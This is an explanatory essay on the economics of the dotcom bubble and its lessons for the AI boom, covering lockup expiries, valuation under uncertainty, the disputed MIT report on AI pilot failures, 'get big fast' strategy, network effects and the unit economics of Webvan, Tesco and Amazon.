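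Demers and Lev found that website visits still helped to explain the prices of consumer internet companies in 2000, after the crash had begun. A site with many regular visitors was still worth more than one with few, but investors paid far less for each visitor. They also stopped valuing a company's advertising spending as they had in 1999, when they treated it as an asset, like a building, that would bring in money for years.

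### How the correction happened

Many investors in 1999 thought internet stock prices were absurd. The usual way to act on such a view is short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found signs that internet stocks had become difficult to short. Nearly half of them were among the hardest tenth of all stocks to borrow, judging by the terms lenders offered in February 2000. Short selling was also risky because a price that was already too high could double again. These obstacles kept many doubters from betting against the stocks, so optimists set the prices.

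The largest group of possible sellers already owned shares but could not yet sell them. Founders, employees and venture funds normally agree not to sell their shares during a lockup period, often six months, after a public offering. Because so many internet companies went public in 1999, many lockups ended in the first half of 2000. By that summer, shares worth almost $300 billion had become free to sell. An average of 0.8 insiders per company sold shares in the month before a lockup ended, usually with special permission, and the average rose to about four in the months afterwards.

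Ofek and Richardson compared each company's shares with an index of internet stocks. In the 21 trading days around the end of the lockup, the period when insiders could not sell, the shares fell about 8.6% relative to the index. They also report a longer-run effect of about a third for lockups before the crash, but most of that is six months of lost outperformance rather than a fall. These shares had been beating the index by 0.23% a day during the lockup, and afterwards they only kept pace with it.

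The wider claim, that expiring lockups burst the bubble, is based on timing. The internet index fell from 1,030 to 430 between 1 March and 30 April 2000, just as unlocked shares, insider sales and new issues were rising fast. The expiring lockups probably contributed, but the study can't separate their effect on the whole market from that of other events in those weeks, including the rise in interest rates.

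On 20 March 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the financial weekly *Barron's* published estimates by Pegasus Research of how long 207 internet companies' cash would last. At least 51 would run out within a year if they kept spending as they had in late 1999. Anyone could have calculated these figures from public accounts. They were rough, since some companies had raised more money since December and others could cut their costs. But people who had worried about internet companies in general could now see which ones were likely to run out of money and when, and the list was available to suppliers and lenders as well as investors.

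A company on such a list needed new funding, which now became scarce for good and bad businesses alike. Goldfarb and colleagues offer an explanation for why venture investment collapsed instead of moving to more cautious businesses. Pension schemes and other investors in a venture fund see much less than its managers do, and learn only years later how an investment turned out. The managers share in the gains but bear little of the losses. Once the early bets had gone wrong, investors could not tell which managers had changed their approach, so they held back from all of them. This is a theoretical model built to fit the events, but it explains why funding also became scarce for small, cheap ventures, which overpricing alone would not explain.

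Dotcom closures also reduced the sales of companies that had looked safe. Portals such as Yahoo earned their money from advertising, and many of their advertisers were dotcoms spending investors' money to attract customers. Some of the revenue that investors took as proof of demand in 1999 had therefore come indirectly from investors. As dotcoms closed, Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. American spending on internet advertising fell from about $8 billion in 2000 to $6 billion in 2002, before established companies took it past its old level in 2004.

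### Whether the high prices were reasonable

Pástor and Veronesi, two financial economists, replied in 2006 that the Nasdaq's prices in March 2000 might have been reasonable given what investors knew. Their argument depends on how dividend growth affects a share's value. A standard formula divides next year's dividend by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. If the dividend is $1, the required return is 10% and investors are sure that the dividend will grow by 5% a year for ever, the share is worth $1 divided by 0.05, or $20.

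If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, for an average of $31.25. Uncertainty makes the share more valuable because the good outcome adds more than the bad one takes away. If investors later learn that growth will be low, the price falls by more than half, even though the earlier price was reasonable. Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's peak and judged that amount plausible, since it would also explain the violent swings in prices. In their account, prices fell when technology companies' profits disappointed in 2000 and 2001.

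Pástor and Veronesi's argument has some merit, since Amazon in 1999 could have become either a bankrupt bookseller or one of the largest companies in the world. The argument also weakens the common objection that share prices assumed implausible growth. Ofek and Richardson calculated that, to justify those prices, internet companies' earnings would have had to grow several times faster than those of the top 2% of companies over the previous forty years. Pástor and Veronesi can answer that a small chance of extreme success accounts for much of the companies' value.

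But uncertainty can't explain why investors would pay more for part of something than for the whole. On 2 March 2000 the network equipment maker 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, the maker of the Palm Pilot, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least one and a half times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed that day at about $95 and 3Com at about $82. Anyone who wanted Palm shares could have got them much more cheaply by buying 3Com, however uncertain Palm's future was. Lamont and Thaler documented this and several similar cases.

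The lockups raise the same difficulty. Investors knew in advance when they would end, so the date gave them no news about future profits, yet prices fell around it. Pástor and Veronesi show that a high price for a company without profits does not prove that investors were foolish. Their argument probably explains part of the Nasdaq's level in early 2000, but less of the price of the most extreme internet stocks.

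Some of the uncertainty was also avoidable. Anyone in 1999 could have tested the traffic claim with simple multiplication, even though nobody could know what Amazon would earn in 2010. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), Odlyzko goes further, arguing that gullibility is the main cause of bubbles and that the authorities who might have stopped them were often among the most gullible.

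### Companies that overstated their use of AI

American regulators have brought cases against companies for exaggerating their AI, a practice known as AI washing. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, accused Workado of claiming that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was right 53% of the time on general text, little better than chance.

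Other companies overstated how much work their software did without people. Presto Automation said that its system for taking spoken orders at drive-through restaurants removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Three months later prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. The prosecutors alleged that effectively none of the purchases were automated and that workers in the Philippines and Romania did the buying.

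These claims were harder to check than the claim implied by a new company name. An investor could visit a renamed company's website and see whether it sold anything, but a customer of Nate saw the same screen whether software or a person had placed the order. The cases are evidence only about particular sellers at particular times. A rival's system might take most drive-through orders without human help, just as Amazon made online shopping work while other shops failed at it.

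Claims about timing and profit seldom reach a regulator, because a forecast can be wrong without being dishonest. Nobody can say yet which kind of mistake led to OpenAI's revenue shortfall in the autumn of 2026. If the missing sales arrive in 2027, the target was too early. If they have gone to a competitor, businesses may be buying as much AI as OpenAI expected, and OpenAI was wrong about which company they would buy it from.

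### The report that 95% of company AI pilots failed

Claims of failure can also be too large. In August 2025, Sheryl Estrada wrote in *Fortune* about a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Estrada (2025), about 5% of companies' AI pilots, or trial projects, led to rapid revenue growth, and the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profits. The 95% failure figure spread within days and unsettled investors in technology shares.

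*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects. It separates general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT from tools built for one task, such as checking contracts. The table gives the share of organisations that reached each stage.

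| Stage | General-purpose assistants | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% comes from the bottom right-hand figure and counts every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, most of which had never tried one. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out that of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general-purpose assistants, about four in five of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The claim in the report also differs from page to page: 95% of organisations get "zero return", 5% of pilots produce millions of dollars in value, or 5% of tools reach production. The table does not support the first two claims.

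Success also has two definitions. Beside the chart, it means that users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and a return measured six months after the pilot. Under the first definition, a tool that saved a little more than it cost would count as a failure, even though it produced a return. The appendix includes the caveat that six months may be too short for complex systems. Six months would also have been too short to judge online retail after the first online shops opened.

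The sample is too small to give a precise rate, since five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the researchers had picked the 52 at random and three had succeeded, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 16%. They did not pick at random, and they warn that companies willing to talk may differ from the rest. *Fortune*'s article made the evidence look stronger by citing 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

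The same caution applies to Wiblin's figure. If 20% of the 52 companies ran pilots, about ten did, and a success rate of a quarter among ten could reflect a true rate of 7% or 65%. Wiblin also says that a quarter of custom tools quickly turned a profit, but the report counted productivity gains alone as success. The report therefore provides no reliable success rate.

The researchers blame the failures mainly on tools that do not learn or remember, and recommend systems of AI agents that do, including NANDA's own technology. According to Wiblin, all four researchers were developing or selling such systems, and the report does not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Their diagnosis could still be right. One lawyer told them that a $50,000 contract tool gave worse results than ChatGPT, and others complained that tools kept repeating mistakes that users had corrected. Those complaints concern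 products from early 2025 or before, which predate most of the agents that companies buy now.

The report also found a benefit that its headline left out. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools for their jobs, but only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. Many workers were paying for their own accounts or using free ones. If an employee uses AI to finish a task an hour early and then goes home, the employee benefits but the company's profits don't change. So when AI appears to bring companies no return, part of the reason may be that their workers get the gain.

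Two months later, a survey by the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective appeared to show the opposite, with 75% of enterprises already seeing a positive return. Romero (2025) compared this result with the MIT report's 95% failure rate in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*. S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of their pilots, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, reported that 31% of the uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share of the year before, but that only one initiative in four was achieving the expected return on growth.

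These numbers conflict less than the headlines about them do. A company can abandon four pilots, keep a fifth that pays for them all, and truthfully report a positive return. It can also have a tool in full production that earns less than managers had hoped. Calculating a failure rate for pilots requires a list made before anyone knows which will succeed, like the venture fund's files on the dotcoms. The MIT researchers acknowledge that they lacked precise figures on how many projects companies had started.

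## Growing fast to shut out rivals

Many dotcoms lost money on purpose. They followed a strategy called "get big fast", which meant spending heavily to win a market before rivals did and earning profits later. An online toy shop might sell below cost, deliver free of charge, advertise on television and lose $100 million in three years. Its investors accepted the losses because they believed four things:

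- The online toy market would end up with one dominant shop.
- The first shop to become large would be that one.
- Its customers would stay when the bargains ended.
- Its later profits would more than repay the $100 million.

The plan can fail if any of these beliefs is wrong. If three large toy shops survive, for example, they may keep undercutting one another and never earn back their losses.

### The economics of getting ahead

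The strategy drew on economists' work on increasing returns. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) defined these as the tendency for whatever is ahead to get further ahead. Coffee growers face the opposite, diminishing returns. A plantation that expands must eventually use worse land, so its costs rise and its competitors keep their share of the market. Arthur gave three reasons why a technology company's lead might grow instead.

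Growing fast can help a technology company shut out rivals for three reasons. First, most of its costs may come before the first sale. The first copy of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later copy cost $3, so the company with the most customers had the lowest cost per copy. Second, some products have network effects, meaning that each user gets more from the product as more people use it. A fax machine, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Third, people who have spent weeks learning one system are reluctant to learn another. Those lost weeks would be a switching cost, which is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to another supplier.

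Arthur's main example was DOS, Microsoft's operating system for IBM's personal computers. Programmers wrote software for DOS because many people used it, and people bought it because it had the software, even though computer professionals thought it was a poor product. Arthur advised companies in such markets to discount heavily at first. Netscape, for example, had given away its browser and won 70% of the market.

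Discounts can make sense because a product with network effects may fail even if many people would like it. Varian (2001), in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, explained this using critical mass. Below a certain number of users, the product is worth less than it costs, so people leave. Above that number, each new user makes it more attractive to the next. A low early price can help the product pass that number.

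These economists were more cautious than many of the people who used their ideas. Arthur grouped retail goods with grain and metals, in the part of the economy where returns diminish, and noted that Prodigy, the first company in online services, had already lost its lead. In *Networks and Positive Feedback*, a chapter of their 1999 book *Information Rules*, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian described the leaders of the information economy as "temporary monopolies" that rivals would probably topple. Varian later added that a smaller company can soon overtake the largest in a market growing by 40% a year.

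Much of this caution did not reach business readers. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that the business press described the advantages of being first far more favourably than academic journals did. In November 1999 Toby Lenk, the head of eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Walmart by saying "We have first mover advantage", and the company failed sixteen months later.

### Liebowitz's objection

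Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, argued that most online businesses did not meet the conditions for the strategy. A parent buying a doll from eToys does not care how many other parents shop there. In *Re-thinking the Network Economy* (2002), he wrote that people had confused doing business over a network with having network effects. Selling online would not greatly increase economies of scale for most shops either. A single seller was therefore no more likely to win the toy market online than on the high street.

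Even where one company does win, it need not be the first. Liebowitz points out in Econlib's *The Internet and Economics* that Altair, VisiCalc and Ampex made the first personal computer, spreadsheet and video recorder, and that all three lost their lead. A leader can keep out a clearly better product only if each customer stays for fear that the others will not switch. Liebowitz and another economist, Stephen Margolis, looked for real cases of this and found none that survived scrutiny. The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard, which a US Navy study had found to be much slower than a rival design. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival design, apparently wrote the study.

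That is a demanding test, however, and a company can profit from much weaker loyalty. Varian describes how Hewlett-Packard sold printers cheaply and then made an estimated $500 million on $2.4 billion of sales of ink and other supplies. Buyers could have switched printers, but few did so to save money on one cartridge. Losing money on the first sale worked because customers could not easily avoid the later purchases. Dotcoms seldom had a similar hold on their customers. A toy buyer could compare prices at another shop in a minute, and even Netscape's users left once Microsoft gave away a browser with Windows.

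Liebowitz wrongly thought that selling groceries online made no sense and that most internet advertising had little room to grow. But the objection about network effects does not depend on these judgements about what people would buy.

Amazon fits Liebowitz's argument less well, because it grew fast and did come to dominate American online retail. Its size lowered the cost of its warehouses and deliveries. From 2000 it also let other sellers list goods beside its own, which gave it a network effect that a simple online shop lacks. Yet it did not shut out rivals early on. Newegg, a computer equipment seller that opened in 2001, had sales of $1.3 billion by 2005 and was the second-largest online-only retailer, according to strategy+business. By then, Amazon's losses since its founding still exceeded its profits by $2 billion.

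### How sensible investors can form a herd

Professional investors funded the strategy anyway. Goldfarb and colleagues explain this with a herding model, in which each investor reasons well from limited information but the group can still make a bad decision.

Suppose venture funds must choose between backing internet companies that plan to grow very fast and backing small, cautious ones. At the start, both plans seem equally likely to be right. Each fund does its own research, which points to the right plan 70% of the time. Funds choose one after another, and each can see what earlier funds chose but not what their research showed.

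The first fund's research favours fast growth, so it backs fast growth. The second fund also backs fast growth, so its research must have favoured it too, assuming that a fund with evenly balanced evidence trusts its own findings. The third fund's research favours small companies, so it has two findings for fast growth and one against. Its own finding cancels out one of the others, which leaves a single finding for fast growth, and a single finding is right 70% of the time. The third fund therefore does best to ignore its own research and back fast growth.

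The fourth fund knows that the third would have backed fast growth whatever its own research showed, so the third fund's choice gives it no new information. The fourth fund is therefore in the same position as the third was, and so is every later fund. All of them may back fast growth because of what the first two funds found.

The first two funds have a 9% chance (30% of 30%) of both being wrong and a 42% chance of disagreeing. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third fund decides as if it were first. Including those cases, the chance that a herd eventually forms around the wrong plan is about 15.5%. If a hundred funds had shared their research and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

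The published model is more complicated, because each fund looks at a different startup and can also put its money in safe bonds. Each fund learns from the others how often fast growth suits internet companies in general. In the researchers' example, the funds start out favouring fast growth, and after five large investments, the sixth fund makes another whatever its own research shows. The researchers think that popular writing on increasing returns gave real funds a similar bias.

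A herd can last only while nobody knows the results. After Christmas 1998, the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, and sales beat a widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion. Sales at least doubled the next Christmas, but few shops made a profit, and by then they could no longer blame start-up problems. In the model, a single failure can end the herd because it was based on so little research.

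The evidence for this is circumstantial because nobody can observe what the funds privately believed. A simpler explanation is that a fund expecting to sell its shares to the public within a year or two could profit from fast growth without believing that the company would ever make money. Funds probably had both motives, which lead to the same investments.

### Why the money left instead of moving to smaller companies

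In the model, venture funds learn from the failures and start backing small companies. But the funds' investors, who have less information and get it later, can't tell that the strategy has changed, so they withdraw anyway.

In the researchers' example, this happens in the eleventh period, after the investors have seen four failures. The small companies that the funds have just backed later succeed, and the investors return in the fourteenth period, when they see the first success. If investors could have seen the change of strategy, they might have kept funding it.

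New commitments to internet venture funds did collapse, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. But the model fits the details less well. It implies that funds would start making smaller investments before share prices fell, yet in the summer of 2000, months after the Nasdaq's peak, the average internet investment was still almost four times its early 1996 size. Goldfarb and colleagues also concede that pension schemes and similar investors probably know a good deal about what their funds are doing. The assumption that investors are ignorant better fits people who bought shares in public offerings.

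### Funding and survival

If getting big fast had been the right strategy, well-funded companies should have lasted longer. Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on the 788 dotcoms in their sample. They estimated each company's risk of closing in a given year, allowing for its age, when it was founded and how it planned to earn money.

Companies that raised more money were about as likely to close as those that raised less. For each near-tripling of the amount raised, the yearly risk of closing was about 2% lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Companies with venture capital had a 23% lower risk than others, but the reported statistics are compatible with anything from half the risk to a risk nearly a fifth higher. The study therefore found no reliable benefit from funding, but it did not rule one out.

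The result is still surprising, because venture funds choose the companies they think most promising, and money should help a company through bad years. The researchers infer that the strategy did enough harm to cancel out these advantages. But they measured how much money a company raised, not how the company spent it. Investors may also close a company that an owner without outside investors would keep running for a modest income, so some of the funded companies may have closed without having been worse businesses.

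The researchers also argue that the belief in fast growth discouraged other companies from entering. A founder who saw that Pets.com already existed might have concluded that the market was taken. The researchers think this left too few internet companies, each spending too much, and that a larger number of cheap experiments would have found more businesses that worked.

### eBay and the exchanges between businesses

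eBay met the conditions that eToys did not. A collector selling a rare stamp wants to reach many bidders, and bidders go where there are many stamps, so buyers and sellers attracted each other. Yahoo opened a rival auction site in the United States and at first charged sellers nothing. Most sellers stayed with eBay because Yahoo had too few buyers to match eBay's bids, according to CCCOnline's *Competing When Network Effects Matter*. Some even bought goods cheaply on Yahoo to take advantage of the difference in prices.

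But eBay did not need years of losses to reach this position. It was profitable before it sold shares to the public. An early draft of *Shakeouts in Digital Markets*, by George Day of the Wharton business school and the consultant Adam Fein, credits it with resisting the urge to grow as quickly as possible. When a network effect is strong, users bring in other users, and the company can spend less on attracting them. The dotcoms that spent the most on advertising often had customers with no reason to bring in others.

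eBay's lead was also weaker abroad. In Japan, Yahoo's local company started auctions a few months before eBay did, and eBay left in 2002. In China, eBay bought the leading auction site, but Alibaba opened a rival called Taobao in 2003 and charged sellers nothing. eBay closed its main Chinese site three years later. Free selling had failed against eBay in the United States but succeeded in China, where most of the future buyers and sellers had not yet come online. That fits Varian's point about markets that are growing quickly.

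In theory, exchanges between businesses resembled eBay. An exchange for laboratory chemicals, for example, would bring together many buyers and suppliers and charge a fee on each sale. The number of exchanges rose from 280 at the end of 1999 to about 1,500 a year later. Day, Fein and Ruppersberger examined what happened next in the final version of *Shakeouts in Digital Markets* (2003). Only 43% of independent exchanges in the eight industries they studied survived from April 2000 to July 2002, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Old Way is the Best Way* (2002).

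Many suppliers had good reason to stay off the exchanges, where their products would appear as a name, a short description and a price beside those of their competitors. In eWeek's *Bare Markets* (2001), an executive at a medical device company called this the company's greatest fear. Market leaders were among those that resisted, and some set up private exchanges where they could control who took part. An exchange without the leading suppliers had less to offer buyers.

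Fees made the problem worse. The exchanges wanted 2% to 5% of each sale, which was more than half of a typical distributor's net profit, according to Day and Fein. A distributor that kept $4 from every $100 of sales would have lost $3 of that to a 3% fee. Competition then pushed some fees down to 0.25%, too little to cover the exchanges' costs.

Buyers were no keener on the exchanges. A builder who ran out of pipe could phone a local distributor and have more delivered to the site that day or the next morning. A factory manager cared more about avoiding a shutdown than about saving a few percent on parts, Fein said in ADTmag's *B2B comes back on a smaller scale* (2003). The exchanges had raced to beat each other, but Fein called them late movers because their main competitors were distributors who had served the same customers for years.

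Having many users did not guarantee a profit. Chemdex, which sold laboratory supplies, had 2,400 suppliers, 37,000 registered users and $150 million in annual revenue when it closed in March 2001. Its gross margin was below 6%, according to Computing's *Chemdex fell through lack of user support*.

Some exchanges found a smaller role. Neoforma gave up its open exchange for medical products and built private ones for hospitals and the suppliers they already used. By the end of 2002, one of these connected 620 hospitals and had handled about $2.1 billion of purchases. Alibaba did well by connecting small Chinese manufacturers with foreign buyers, who previously had no easy way to find each other.

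### Whether AI products have network effects

Streitfeld, in *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom*, quotes Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist and major AI investor, who calls the internet a network and AI a computer. Horowitz meant this as encouragement, because a computer is useful to its first owner, while an online shop in 1996 could reach only a small part of the population. But this difference also removes one of the main reasons to expect a single winner. An accountant who asks a chat assistant to check a spreadsheet gets no direct benefit from its millions of other users.

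There may be weaker, indirect effects. A provider with more users sees more of what people ask and which answers they reject, which may help it improve its models. Software developers may also build tools for the most popular model, as they once did for DOS. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, has reduced that second effect. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and OpenAI adopted it a few months later, so a developer can write one connection to a company's customer records and use it with models from both. Varian observed that dominant companies with established networks usually prefer not to connect with rivals, so OpenAI's adoption of the protocol suggests that it did not think it had such a network to protect.

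### How easily companies switch models

A business that pays for a model by the request can often switch providers with small changes to its software. Testing the new model takes more work, because instructions that work well with one model may give worse results with another. A bank that has spent months checking an assistant's answers has to check them again. Switching from a coding agent or chat assistant is also harder once a company has saved instructions and records of past work in it and employees are used to it.

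Surveys from 2025 suggest that companies often used several AI models but seldom switched providers. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 heads of corporate technology and found that 37% used at least five models. A survey by Menlo Ventures, another venture firm, found that only 11% of teams building on models had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

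Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, and that Anthropic had overtaken it with 32%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. The two findings can both be true, because in a market growing this fast a leader can keep nearly all its customers and still lose its lead if new spending goes elsewhere. Both surveys are more than a year old, and companies have since given agents much more of their work. That could make switching harder, because an agent that handles a whole process is harder to test than one that drafts an email.

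### Funding and prices in the AI boom

AI startups received 64% of venture investment in 2025, compared with 80% for internet companies in 2000, according to Streitfeld. By late 2026 the largest model providers needed more money than venture funds could easily supply. Anthropic's share offering that November raised nearly as much as all American venture funds invested in 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

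AI's 64% share does not prove that investors are following each other, because it includes small companies with paying customers as well as those spending billions on the chance of dominating a market. The herding model applies when funds back the same plan before anyone knows whether it works. AI companies' sales become known within months, but it may take years to learn whether their spending on models and data centres will pay off. In that time, investors could follow each other into funding that spending even if demand for AI is real.

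Some AI prices are below cost, though outsiders can't easily tell how many. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and advertising so far covers only part of the cost of answering them. A provider may also price below cost by mistake rather than to shut out rivals. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Either way, the provider recovers the loss only if enough of those users stay and later bring in more than they cost.

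### Whether size protects a model provider

Model providers have a better case for growing fast than online toy shops had. They pay to train a model before they can sell it, as Microsoft paid to develop Windows, so a provider with twice the revenue can spend more on its next model without charging each customer more. Computing power also limits research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy more computing power, which helps produce the next model. If models take over more of the research, the company with the best one may pull further ahead. This could happen without a network effect, as long as buyers prefer better models.

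But Microsoft could sell the same version of Windows for years, whereas a model provider has to keep paying for new models to keep up with its rivals. Other companies can also learn from the leader's work. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best one OpenAI then sold.

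A provider also can't easily outlast its competitors by accepting losses. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work from large, profitable businesses, which Streitfeld gives as the main reason to expect a milder ending than in 2000. That may well protect those companies' shareholders, but it makes growing fast less likely to work for anyone else. A toy shop in 1999 could hope that its rivals would run out of money first, but OpenAI can't expect that of Google. Economies of scale in AI may therefore leave only a few large model providers, but more than one.

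Most application companies have a weaker case for growing fast. A company that uses AI to answer telephones for dental practices gains little advantage over rivals from serving a thousand of them, since one practice's patients don't care which system another uses. A competitor can rent the same model. To switch, a practice has to connect its appointment book to the new system and check that calls still go to the right place. If that takes an afternoon, a seller that loses $2,000 to win each practice may lose the customer as soon as it raises its price.

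## Whether each sale earns money

A company that loses money while it grows may still have a sound business, depending on what it earns from each sale. This amount, called the contribution per sale, is the price minus the costs the sale causes, not counting fixed costs such as warehouses or research.

Suppose an online grocer sells an order of food for $100. It pays suppliers $75 for the food and staff $30 to pick and deliver the order, so it loses $5. On a million such orders it would lose $5 million, not counting the cost of its warehouse and website.

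Growth helps only if it lowers the cost of each order. A larger grocer might buy the same food for $72 and have more customers on each street, so its vans could make more stops an hour. A driver who costs $30 an hour adds $15 to each order at two deliveries an hour, but only $6 at five. Together these changes would turn the $5 loss into a $7 gain. A dotcom with a negative contribution in its first year could therefore still become profitable, but its founders needed to know which cost would fall, and at what number of orders.

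Kozmo, which started in New York in 1998, had little room for such improvements. Its couriers brought videos, snacks and magazines within an hour, at first with no delivery charge and no minimum order. The profit on a tub of ice cream could hardly cover the cost of delivering it by bicycle. Kozmo lost $26.3 million in 1999 on sales of $3.5 million, according to its March 2000 prospectus. Part of that loss came from opening in new cities, so the loss on the orders themselves was smaller. Kozmo closed in April 2001.

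### What a customer is worth

Companies also spend money to attract customers, and a small gain on each order may not cover that cost. Suppose a customer brings in a contribution of $6 a month, and churn, the share of customers who leave, is 5% a month. Of every 100 customers, 95 remain after one month and 54 after a year. The average customer stays for 20 months (1 divided by 0.05) and is worth about $120. If the company spends $200 on advertising to win a customer, it loses $80 on each one even though every order makes money. Churn would have to fall to 3% for the company to break even.

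A profitable customer can still take too long to earn back what the company spent to win them. At 2% churn, the same customer is worth $300, but the company waits about four and a half years to recover its $200. Most dotcoms in 2000 did not have enough cash to wait that long. The calculation is also right only if new customers are as loyal as earlier ones, and people who come for a discount often aren't.

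### Webvan, Tesco and FreshDirect

Webvan tried to lower the cost of each grocery order with automation. In its warehouses, conveyors carried boxes to workers so they didn't have to walk along shelves. Webvan designed its first warehouse, in Oakland, California, to handle about 8,000 orders a day. According to strategy+business, each of these warehouses could match the sales of 18 supermarkets.

In the summer of 1999 Webvan signed a $1 billion contract with the construction company Bechtel for 26 more warehouses. Its Oakland service had opened to the public only in June, so the $395,000 of sales it reported for the first half of the year was a poor measure of demand. Webvan therefore ordered the other warehouses before it knew whether the first one worked.

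Webvan built only three of the large warehouses, and they ran at 30% to 40% of capacity. In Oakland that would be about 2,400 to 3,200 orders a day. Suppose such a warehouse costs $80,000 a day to run, however busy it is. That is $10 an order at its full capacity of 8,000 orders, but almost $29 at 2,800, which is more than the whole $25 margin on $100 of food, even before delivery costs. Webvan had assumed in its forecasts that the warehouses would be busy. In 2000 it lost $453 million on sales of $178.5 million, though part of the loss came from buying a rival, HomeGrocer.

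Webvan could therefore have failed even with a positive contribution on each order. If each order brings in $10 before warehouse costs, growth helps, but the company needs 8,000 orders a day to cover daily warehouse costs of $80,000. A company that falls short may be able to reach that volume if its cash lasts.

Tesco, a British supermarket chain, avoided the problem by sending staff with trolleys around its existing shops to pick online orders. It charged £5 for delivery. Walking the aisles is slower than using a conveyor, so each order probably cost more to pick than it would have in a Webvan warehouse running at capacity. But Tesco could start in a new town with a few pickers and a van, and add more as orders arrived. It also saved on advertising because its customers already knew its name. In the year to February 2001 it sold £237 million of goods online, about twice Webvan's sales.

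Tesco's costs were lower partly because it was already paying for its shops' buildings, stock and managers. Its online profit depended on how much of those costs it charged to online orders, and some of those orders only replaced a visit to the shop. When online orders outgrew some of its shops, Tesco opened a warehouse in Croydon, south London, in 2006 for online orders alone. Ocado, another British grocer, used automated warehouses from the start. It began deliveries in 2002 and reported its first annual pre-tax profit for 2014. Automated grocery delivery could become profitable, but it needed far more time than Webvan had.

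FreshDirect also used a large central warehouse, but it had only one, in Queens, a short drive from a great many New York households. By 2006, strategy+business reported, it had recently become profitable, with 250,000 customers and estimated sales of $150 million a year. Those sales come to about $50 a month per customer. The company adjusted its methods in one place for several years before expanding, so a mistake there did not affect 25 other cities. New York is unusually dense, though, so FreshDirect's success there did not prove that the same system would be profitable in Atlanta.

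### How Amazon reached its first profit

Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000, but its sales brought in more than they cost. The table, calculated from its annual accounts, breaks down each $100 of sales. It leaves out interest, write-offs and other items unrelated to running the shop that year.

| For each $100 of sales | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and shipping | $76.30 | $74.40 |
| Warehouses, customer service and card payments | $15.00 | $12.00 |
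| Left after those costs | $8.70 | $13.60 |
| Marketing | $6.50 | $4.40 |
| Technology | $9.80 | $7.70 |
| General administration | $3.90 | $2.90 |
| Result | −$11.50 | −$1.40 |

The amount left after the first two rows slightly understates the contribution, because some warehouse costs are fixed. That amount was positive in both years, so growth could reduce Amazon's losses. Amazon also cut costs. In January 2001 it announced that it would close a warehouse and lay off about 1,300 people, 15% of its staff. That year its sales rose 13% while its spending on warehouses and customer service fell by a tenth. It made its first profit in the last quarter of 2001, $5 million on sales of $1.1 billion.

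Amazon could also use its customers' money before it paid its suppliers. Suppose a book arrives on 1 March, a customer pays for it on 21 March, and Amazon pays the publisher on 30 April. Amazon holds the customer's money for forty days. At the end of 2000 it owed suppliers $485 million and held only $175 million of inventory. Much of the difference came from Christmas sales, and Amazon had to pay it out early in 2001. This funding grows while sales grow, and disappears if sales fall or suppliers ask for earlier payment. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year.

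Amazon had also borrowed €690 million, about $680 million, by selling bonds to European investors in February 2000. The timing was largely luck. The Nasdaq peaked the following month, and a few months later Amazon could hardly have raised as much on similar terms.

It is less clear how much the luck mattered. Amazon had about $1 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2001. Without the bonds, it would still have had a few hundred million dollars if nothing else had changed. But suppliers who saw so little cash might have demanded earlier payment, which could have used up the rest. The bond sale probably protected Amazon more from a panic among suppliers than from its ordinary losses. Webvan also had good timing, raising $375 million from the public in November 1999, but it still failed.

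### What it costs to answer a customer

Most earlier software cost its maker almost nothing each time a customer used it. A word processor, for example, ran on the customer's own computer. Running an AI model costs the seller money each time, so an AI company, like a grocer, can earn little or lose money on a sale, even before overhead.

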